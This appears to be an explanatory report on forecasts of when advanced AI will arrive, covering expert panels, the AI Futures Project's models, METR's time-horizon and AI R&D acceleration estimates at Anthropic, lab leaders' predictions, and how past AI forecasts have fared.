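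Critics pointed out in November 2025 that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. One expert might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panelist chooses "rapid", and expect no one to choose it otherwise. Both would answer 23%, even though the first sees no chance of rapid progress.

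They also objected to the options. Even the slow scenario had AI handling about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots that could unload some people's dishwashers. Anyone who expected less progress had to pick it anyway. A member of the institute's team replied that the wording "best matching" covered slower outcomes too, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

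The institute correctly rewrote its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The 23% is therefore not the experts' odds of fast progress. The institute defended the question's design, which lets it score forecasts of something as subjective as the general pace of progress. The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids this flaw by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, although that is still a forecast of a vote.

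### Why do panels disagree by decades in the same year?

In February 2026, fifty-nine leaders and thinkers in AI safety estimated when AI would be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Their median estimate was 2033.

| Group, 2026 | Even odds by | What the AI must do | Condition on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, spring | 2031 | Far outperform the best human at every cognitive task | None |
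| Metaculus, February | 2033 | Pass four tests, one of them physical | None |
| AI safety leaders, February | 2033 | Over 90% of jobs, including physical ones | Cheaper than people |
| LEAP experts, April–May | about 2057 | Outperform top professionals at most non-physical work | At most five times the cost of people |

Differences in definition can't explain this order, because Sentinel sets the highest standard for cognitive ability of the four and still gives the earliest date. One commenter on the forecast said their own median could be anywhere from a few years to a few centuries away, depending on how Sentinel defined "much better". Sentinel replied that the precise definition wasn't worth much worry in a regular newsletter. That is reasonable for a newsletter, but the imprecision makes Sentinel's date hard to compare with anyone else's.

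The cost condition also explains little. If the first system cost 100 times a human wage, recent price trends would bring it down to five times the wage within about three years. The price cap would add decades to a forecast only if the forecaster expected the first system to be extraordinarily expensive. The AI safety leaders' question also had a stricter cost condition than LEAP's and included physical work, yet their date was 24 years earlier.

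Some of the gap arises because Sentinel excludes slowdowns and catastrophes, while LEAP's experts had to allow for them. In 2023, Samotsvety judged AGI by 2030 to be about 20% more likely if China neither blockaded nor invaded Taiwan, which would have raised its forecast from 31% to about 37%. A few adjustments of roughly that size could move a median by several years, but probably not by 24.

The remaining explanation is who the forecasters are. Someone who already expects AGI soon is more likely to work in AI safety, join a team that forecasts catastrophes or keep returning to an AGI question on Metaculus. The institute chose LEAP's experts mainly for their standing in their fields. Profession by itself seems to matter little. In LEAP's first three waves, only 32 of 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts showed a statistically significant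 difference, not many more than the roughly 20 expected by chance.

The effect of knowing about AI is harder to separate from selection, because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to study it. There is some evidence that knowledge matters. Todd found that superforecasters underestimated progress in the 18 months to October 2026 by more than AI experts did. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts', while in LEAP their date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'. The comparison is loose because the questions and the experts were different, but the change is what we would expect if capable forecasters had started out knowing little about AI and then learned.

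The groups with early dates also overlap. Sentinel recruits from Samotsvety, and Eli Lifland, one of Samotsvety's leaders, forecasts for the AI Futures Project. Their agreement on early dates is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent groups would be, because their members have been reading each other's work and arguing with each other for years.

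## What made model-based forecasts lengthen in 2025 and shorten in 2026?

The AI Futures Project publishes its models, parameter values and reasons for each revision, so readers can trace why its dates moved. During 2025 its forecasters pushed back their forecast for the full automation of coding by several years, mainly because they lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping with AI research. In 2026 they moved the forecast earlier. Coding agents had improved faster than they expected, and in November METR estimated that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress considerably.

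The table gives each forecaster's median for the Automated Coder, which could replace a leading lab's coding staff.

| Forecast made | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | 2030 | – |
| December 2025 | late 2029 | 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

Lifland's first figure is for a slightly stronger milestone, which the group then called the superhuman coder. In November 2026 the group focused on the harder Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), and every author thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

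### From task length to a date

The group's December 2025 model relied on METR's time horizon. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an AI model. It then fits a curve to the model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂h − log₂t)))

Here t is how long a task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the model succeeds half the time. For 80% success, log₂h − log₂t must equal ln(4)/β. If β is 0.6, that is 2.3 doublings, so a model with a 50% horizon of 15 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 3 hours. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and the model itself might finish a 15-hour task in twenty minutes.

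To get a date, a forecaster has to choose the horizon at which AI could replace a coding staff, and then count doublings:

months = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

If the 80% horizon is 3 hours today and the target is one working year, or about 2,000 hours, the horizon must double about 9.4 times (log₂(2,000/3)) to reach it. At four months per doubling, that takes about 37.5 months, or just over three years.

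| Target for the 80% horizon | Doublings from 3 hours | 4 months each | 5.5 months each | 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 5.8 | 1.9 years | 2.7 years | 3.4 years |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 9.4 | 3.1 years | 4.3 years | 5.5 years |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 11.0 | 3.7 years | 5.0 years | 6.4 years |
| A century of work (200,000 hours) | 16.0 | 5.3 years | 7.3 years | 9.3 years |

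Tripling the target horizon adds only six months at the fastest of these rates. A century-long horizon isn't an absurd target, since a hundred engineers together do a century of work every year. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does.

The doublings might also get faster. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, AI reaches the working year in about 25 months and the century in about 33. Even infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months. The choice of target then hardly matters, but the forecast depends heavily on the 10%, which is very hard to estimate from a short and noisy series. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, people disagree strongly about this acceleration, so their predictions differ vastly.

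### The delay of 2025

The AI Futures Model adds a simulated feedback loop to this trend. A lab's computing power and software determine how capable its AI is. More capable AI does more of the coding and is better at choosing experiments. The AI's work, the human staff and the computing power available for experiments determine how quickly the software improves, and better software makes the next AI more capable.

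The group's December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than its April 2025 model had. The group attributed most of the difference to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. If the Automated Coder is six years of research away at the old pace, it would take four years with AI making that research 1.5 times faster on average, but almost five and a half with AI making it only 1.1 times faster. Forecasters who agree about how hard the problem is can therefore differ by about a year and a half because they make different guesses about AI's help. There was little good data on that help in 2025, and in August 2026 the group said it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the *AI 2027* scenario began.

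The 2025 delay was largely a correction to a model, so it is weak evidence that AI progress had slowed. The April 2025 model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but Lifland's own median was already 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found.

### Faster doublings in early 2026

METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. In early 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised set of tasks that included more long ones and dropped some flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the release, put the new rate at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning would make up a sizable share of labs' spending on computation.

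The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, responded to the new data. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the table above, Kokotajlo's two changes shorten the wait from 5 years to 3.1, and the faster doubling accounts for most of the reduction. The update also cited the commercial success of coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release.

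The measurements behind the faster trend were poor. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best model's 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, was at about five hours. In March, Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, but with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range runs from hardly any improvement over Opus 4.5 to almost four doublings in two and a half months. Few of METR's tasks were long enough to narrow it, and METR had often guessed how long the longest ones would take a person. The newsletter Understanding AI concluded that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artifact.

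Other measures suggest that the acceleration was real. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several types of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, an explanation that doesn't require AI to be doing research. That spring, Todd similarly concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much.

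The 50% horizon also varies greatly between kinds of work. Redwood Research estimates that it is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks for software tasks that can be checked easily and with few resources, but only a third to a half as long for randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies. If METR's figure is 12 hours, the horizon is about 240 hours on the easily checked tasks and 4 to 6 hours on the internal tasks, which are closer to what an Automated Coder would have to do.

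### Estimating AI's help directly

For these reasons the August update added two other methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in Epoch AI's index of general ability. The group prefers the other, which uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a lab's programmers. An uplift of 1 means AI provides no speedup, so the forecasters extrapolate uplift minus 1.

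Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled programmers' speed (an uplift of 2), that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives the resulting date for an Automated Coder as May 2028.

The weak point is the starting value for uplift. METR had measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but thought this was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study where they might have to work without it. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 4 in an April survey, which was probably too high.

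| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (METR's lowest figure) | 5 months | April 2030 |
| 1.2 (METR's highest figure) | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 4 (Anthropic's survey) | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 4 (Anthropic's survey) | 3.5 months | May 2027 |

The shorter doubling time comes from the same survey. Reported uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 had grown twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The group lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because employees were by then using Claude Mythos Preview, which was above Anthropic's long-run trend.

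When Kokotajlo ran the full model with each of the three methods, the dates nearly agreed, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement probably shouldn't have added much confidence, because he had guessed the parameters for all three methods himself, and someone who already expects automated coding around 2028 will tend to find parameters reasonable if they produce a date near 2028. The group acknowledges this possibility, though its members tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters. Kokotajlo then moved the model's date one month earlier because events had followed *AI 2027* fairly closely.

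His colleagues trusted the model less. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for undiscovered errors and training data shortages. Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60%.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supplied the evidence that changed the group's forecasts most. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

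They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
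| The same, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the Anthropic-only figure better for this purpose. The estimate also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate.

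METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the change, but thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed a good deal in late 2025. It found no bottleneck that would obviously stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and used that right on a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz notes that the analysis of possible bottlenecks was among the material removed, and he thinks METR was hinting at a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.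 Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR itself couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

The removals matter more because Anthropic had already described its own acceleration differently in public and in private. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's public report in August said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

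Anthropic crosses a threshold in its safety policy when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In early November the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued from the METR report that the company had already done so. Cotra took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

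### From twice as fast to 2027

In an update published five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times faster. This fits METR's figures, since 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. The same calculation gives 1.2 if the total speed-up is 1.3, and 2.4 if it is 3.

A 1.7-fold gain in overall progress means much more than employees working 1.7 times as fast. Suppose coding is half of a researcher's job and AI makes it eight times faster. The whole job then takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 of the old time, so the researcher is only about 1.8 times as fast. Progress speeds up by less than that, because the experiments still need as much computing power as before. (The eightfold figure is how much more code each Anthropic engineer was producing by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls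 it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity.)

The forecasters then estimated the arrival of a SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent progress in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| AI's help with research per point of ability, extended | July or December 2027 |
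| Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does, extended | late 2027 |
| Speed-up reported by employees, extended exponentially | mid-2028 |

They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028.

The earliest date is the least convincing. In August even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. The group kept the few simulated histories in which it happened and looked at what followed. This is the right procedure if the model is sound and events took an unlikely turn, but such a surprising result also suggests that the model is wrong. If so, its rare fast histories may be a bad guide to what will really happen. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but couldn't reach a firm conclusion. When they also required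 the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the date moved later.

The other methods don't need the full model, but they aren't independent of each other. Most use Anthropic's data, and several extrapolate a recent rise linearly or exponentially without allowing for obstacles.

A SAR probably depends most on research taste, and the evidence about that ability conflicts. Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at it on tasks with checkable answers. METR got a much less favorable result on work that requires judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the time horizon with longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's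 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing useful experiments would be a large part of a SAR's work, so this counts against a date early in 2027, although the update found rapid improvement elsewhere.

### Did AI cause the acceleration?

Tadepalli published an explanation of METR's report that largely accepted it, but withdrew some of that support two weeks later in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026).

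The most important objection is that extra computing power for experiments may have sped up progress. METR ruled out training computation as the main cause, but not experimental computation. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, doubling experimental computation relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times faster with no change in AI's help. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic almost certainly did expand its experimental computation, because a lab has good reason to give researchers more computing power when they become more productive.

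Tadepalli also doubts the reported productivity gains. Anthropic staff answered informal polls with emoji, and the speed-up they reported reached 12-fold in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but others, including Tadepalli, had used them to show that AI could account for the whole acceleration. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would be better off firing 98% of its researchers, or losing 91% of its experimental computing power, than giving up its best models.

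OpenAI had asked its researchers about such trade-offs. The median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply that researchers work about 1.3 times as fast, but that overall progress is only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

This is a good reason to distrust the emoji polls, but the OpenAI figure probably understates AI's contribution. The researchers compared the newest AI with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, so their answers leave out whatever help GPT-5.2 gave. The numbers also fall short of METR's main estimate. If experimental computation contributes a factor of 1.24 and AI contributes 1.12, together they make progress about 1.4 times as fast. That matches the estimate for all developers but leaves much of Anthropic's 1.9 unexplained, though Tadepalli expects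 AI's true contribution to be somewhat higher.

If experimental computation doubled relative to trend, it would account for about a third of a 1.9-fold acceleration on a logarithmic scale. AI would then account for at most two-thirds, and its speed-up would be about 1.5-fold instead of 1.7-fold. That would still be well above what most people expected. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted 1.15-fold to 1.3-fold for the year.

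Tadepalli's other main point is that METR's evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research doesn't show what would follow a SAR. People who expect a long wait for AI that matches experts in every field often accept that AI speeds up AI research, but think that progress elsewhere will depend on data that labs can't easily collect. METR's report has no evidence against this view. Anyone who takes 2027 from the November update as a date for human-level AI is therefore assuming a step from a SAR to human-level AI that the new evidence doesn't cover.

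*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarizes a late November debate that centered on a similar disagreement. Kokotajlo put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at above 50%. Ege Erdil, the other debater, put it at about 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

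If AI help were the main cause of fast progress, other leading labs should show it too. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI was writing most of the lab's production code, but people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and investment in the organization.

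Tadepalli adds that DeepMind's public models had recently caught up with those of its competitors. If better internal models were giving Anthropic and OpenAI a decisive advantage in research, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. This is reasonable evidence against a runaway lead, but weaker evidence against a 1.5-fold speed-up, which Google, with its computing power, could perhaps match for a while by other means.

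At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International. This seems to conflict with the October report. Much may have changed in a few weeks, or he may have been using the phrase for any help from AI. Both statements could also be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a lab might need more and more help from AI just to keep progress steady. The October report is still the better evidence because it came with measurements.

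OpenAI's data look more like Anthropic's. On November 22 the company published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly its models, before any further training, predict text they haven't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

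The usual scaling laws predict that loss will fall more and more slowly if computation grows at a steady rate. Under a typical law, each tenfold increase in computation might cut the loss by 11%, so a loss of 1 falls to 0.89 and then to 0.79. A sevenfold acceleration in that fall therefore requires a large change in computation, data or methods. It doesn't mean that the models' abilities are growing seven times faster, since nobody knows how much more useful work a given fall in loss makes possible. It also doesn't identify the cause, because a new training method that people invented could produce the same curve as one that AI invented.

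OpenAI's record makes it harder to dismiss Anthropic's acceleration as peculiar to one company's benchmark scores. The evidence from the three labs supports the claim that progress sped up at some of them in 2026 better than it supports METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the speedup.

### What company leaders have predicted

The leaders of these labs have seen the private evidence all along, but their dates have not moved in step.

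| Leader | Earlier statement | Later statements |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2021: AI will do "almost everything" some decades after 2031 | 2024: superintelligence is possible in "a few thousand days"; 2025: a goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2023: AI could pass for a well-educated person in conversation within two or three years | 2024: "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026; 2025: Anthropic expects it by late 2026 or early 2027 |
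| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 2023: AGI is perhaps a few years away, perhaps a decade | 2025: five to ten years; January 2026: even odds by the end of the decade |

Altman's dates have moved earlier by far the most. In September 2024 he said two to three thousand days, which means between early 2030 and late 2032. Amodei's dates have slipped a little. He has usually put the milestone about two years ahead, but he has also made it more demanding. The definition of "powerful AI" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Redwood Research uses, requires far more than holding a good conversation. Hassabis has stayed close to 2030 or a few years after it.

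All three men run labs that compete for researchers, customers and money, and forecasting early dates helps attract them. Hassabis may have the least to gain, since Google can pay for its AI out of other profits. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR's staff were in its offices. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, wrote that the sale could be the largest ever. During the same weeks, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. A close date makes that request more urgent and the shares more attractive.

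Some incentives push the other way. Anthropic had a reason to keep its public estimate of the speed-up below twofold, because its own policy treats a twofold speed-up as a warning. METR had less at stake because it is funded by donations and takes no payment from the labs, although they give it access to their models and free use of them. Investors can sue over a false statement in a share prospectus, so Anthropic's admission in its prospectus that it might soon reach the threshold deserves more weight than a date its chief executive gives in an essay or on a podcast.

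## How accurate have past forecasts been?

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and every date that has passed was too early. This record can only show errors in one direction, because a forecast that is too late can't be proven wrong until the AI arrives. Forecasts of narrower abilities can be proven too early or too late within a few years. Since 2020, most of those from surveys and tournaments have underestimated progress, while the boldest public predictions have mostly overestimated it.

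### The older record

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied 257 predictions that researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) had collected from the literature since 1950. Ninety-five gave a date for human-level AI, which Armstrong reduced to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. The years varied widely, but over a third of these predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. *AI timeline predictions*, a blog post on the same data, excludes predictions more than 75 years ahead and gives the share as 40%. If the predictions had been spread evenly between 0 and 75 years ahead, only about 13% would fall in any ten-year band.

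Armstrong and Sotala had expected the forecasts to be poor. Experts judge well when a task repeats and they soon learn whether they were right, but nobody gets that feedback about a machine that doesn't exist yet. They also claimed that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Of the 62 predictions they counted as expert, 34% put AI 16 to 25 years away, compared with 39% of the 33 non-expert predictions.

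That comparison was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces the mistake to a spreadsheet column that recorded how each person made their prediction. One possible entry was "expert authority", which Armstrong and Sotala took to mean that the person was an expert. Moravec, Kurzweil and Good each appeared on both sides of the comparison. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and said Katja Grace of AI Impacts had spotted the error because the data were public.

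Armstrong then compared the groups again, using a new classification by field.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to predict a wait of 10 to 25 years. This doesn't show which group forecast better, because most of the dates they predicted were still in the future. People who expect AGI soon also have more reason to work on it.

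The data are too thin to show that AI is always twenty years away, though the cluster of predictions around twenty years is often taken as proof. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the collection, has only 65 predictions, most of them made within twenty years of each other. Muehlhauser found that about 70% came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, and one interviewer's series in 2011 and 2012. A forecast of "15 to 25 years" in those interviews meant a date between 2026 and 2037, so it is too early to call it a failure.

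The earliest predictions failed. All six from before 1980 gave waits of less than 30 years. The median for the whole collection is 30 years, so all six would fall below it by chance only 1.6% of the time. In 1962 Good guessed that human-level AI would arrive in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his guess to 1994, give or take ten years. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

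Even so, Muehlhauser found that people exaggerate how wild the early forecasts were. A much-cited 1970 article in *Life* quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, and the article was unreliable; it called Alan Turing "Ronald". In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years and 32% in 20 to 50 years. The other 42% correctly expected it to take more than 50 years. Muehlhauser thinks the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs, and that few experts were forecasting human-level AI.

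### Do people expect AI just in time to save them?

A popular explanation for singularitarian dates is that people who hope technology will save them from death predict that it will arrive just before they die. The writer Kevin Kelly called this the Maes–Garreau law. Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, reportedly found that people's predicted dates for uploading minds into computers matched the years in which they would turn seventy, but nobody kept the data, according to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*.

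Predictions of human-level AI don't cluster around the end of the predictor's life. If everyone expected AI to arrive when they were 80, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of 50 years and a 60-year-old a wait of 20, so the correlation between age and predicted wait would be −1. In the cleaned dataset, it is −0.017. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death.

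AI Impacts points out that this bias should be stronger for events that might actually prevent someone's death, such as uploading or the singularity. The data on human-level AI are therefore not a perfect test. Kurzweil, born in 1948, fits the pattern only partly. He will be 81 in 2029, his date for human-level AI, but 97 in 2045, his date for the singularity.

A weaker version of the law, that many people predict AI will arrive within their lifetimes, is true. But this isn't evidence of bias, because a forty-year-old who expects AI in twenty years will usually expect to be alive then.

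### Scoring Moravec, Kurzweil and Vinge

The early singularitarians made some forecasts that we can check now.

| Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Moravec (1988): supercomputers match the brain's computing power by 2010 | Right, with years to spare |
| Moravec (1998): home computers match it before 2030 | Right, by about 2025 |
| Kurzweil (1999): a $1,000 device matches it by 2019 | Wrong by his own estimate of the brain |
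| Kurzweil (2005): supercomputers do 10^16 calculations per second by about 2010 | Nearly right (late 2011) |
| Kurzweil (2005): personal computers do the same by about 2020 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil (2005): working models of the brain's regions by the mid-2020s | Wrong |
| Kurzweil (2005): a machine passes the Turing test by 2029 | Open |
| Vinge (1993): superhuman intelligence arrives between 2005 and 2030 | Open |

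Moravec's hardware forecasts hold up very well. IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer passed 100 trillion operations per second in 2005, ten times his 1980s estimate for the brain. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a $999 graphics card released in January 2025, does about 56 trillion operations per second at standard precision and more than 100 trillion at the lower precision that AI programs use. The card is roughly 200,000 times as powerful as the machines Moravec described in 1998, so computing power doubled about every 18 months. This was the middle of his three rates, which had given a date of 2024.

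For two decades, supercomputers have had the power Moravec estimated human-level AI would need, but it hasn't arrived. Either his estimate was too low or, as McCarthy had thought, researchers also needed better ideas.

Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous list of failed predictions, includes Kurzweil's forecast for 2019. His later forecast that personal computers would reach 10^16 calculations per second in 2020 was also wrong. At standard precision, the $999 card is almost 180 times too slow. If hardware improves 1.3-fold a year, closing that gap will take until the mid-2040s. The calculation behind his 2045 singularity needs $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second, which would happen around 2130 at the same rate. Reaching that level by 2045 would require price-performance to improve about fourfold every year.

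Kurzweil also expected the software to come from detailed scans of the human brain. By the end of 2024, the largest brain that neuroscientists had fully mapped was a fruit fly's, with about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. Companies instead developed AI by training neural networks on huge amounts of text. Kurzweil may still be right about the Turing test in 2029, and the website AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) rates a forecast of that milestone "on track". If he is right, it will be partly by luck, because he was wrong about how the software would be developed.

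Vinge was right that superhuman intelligence wouldn't arrive before 2005. About 85% of his 26-year window has passed, and the remaining years include those that the AI Futures Project considers most likely. But a window that long is easier to hit than a single date.

### Forecasts made since 2020

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made forecasts about several AI milestones that have since been reached. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual outcomes.

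| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four outcomes are far from independent, because better language models improved all of them, so it is fairer to count them as one large surprise than as four. If they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. Across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group's typical member did better than a rule that extended the current trend.

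An earlier set of forecasts on Metaculus had more mixed results. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers, and Open Philanthropy (2023) found no overall bias. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They may also have slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies. Most of these questions closed before ChatGPT's release or soon after.

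Todd compared forecasts from several groups with AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders usually predicted slightly faster progress than occurred, and Todd suggests reading "in six months" from one of them as 6 to 18 months. Todd also scored forecasts made as a member of the LEAP panel.

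| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
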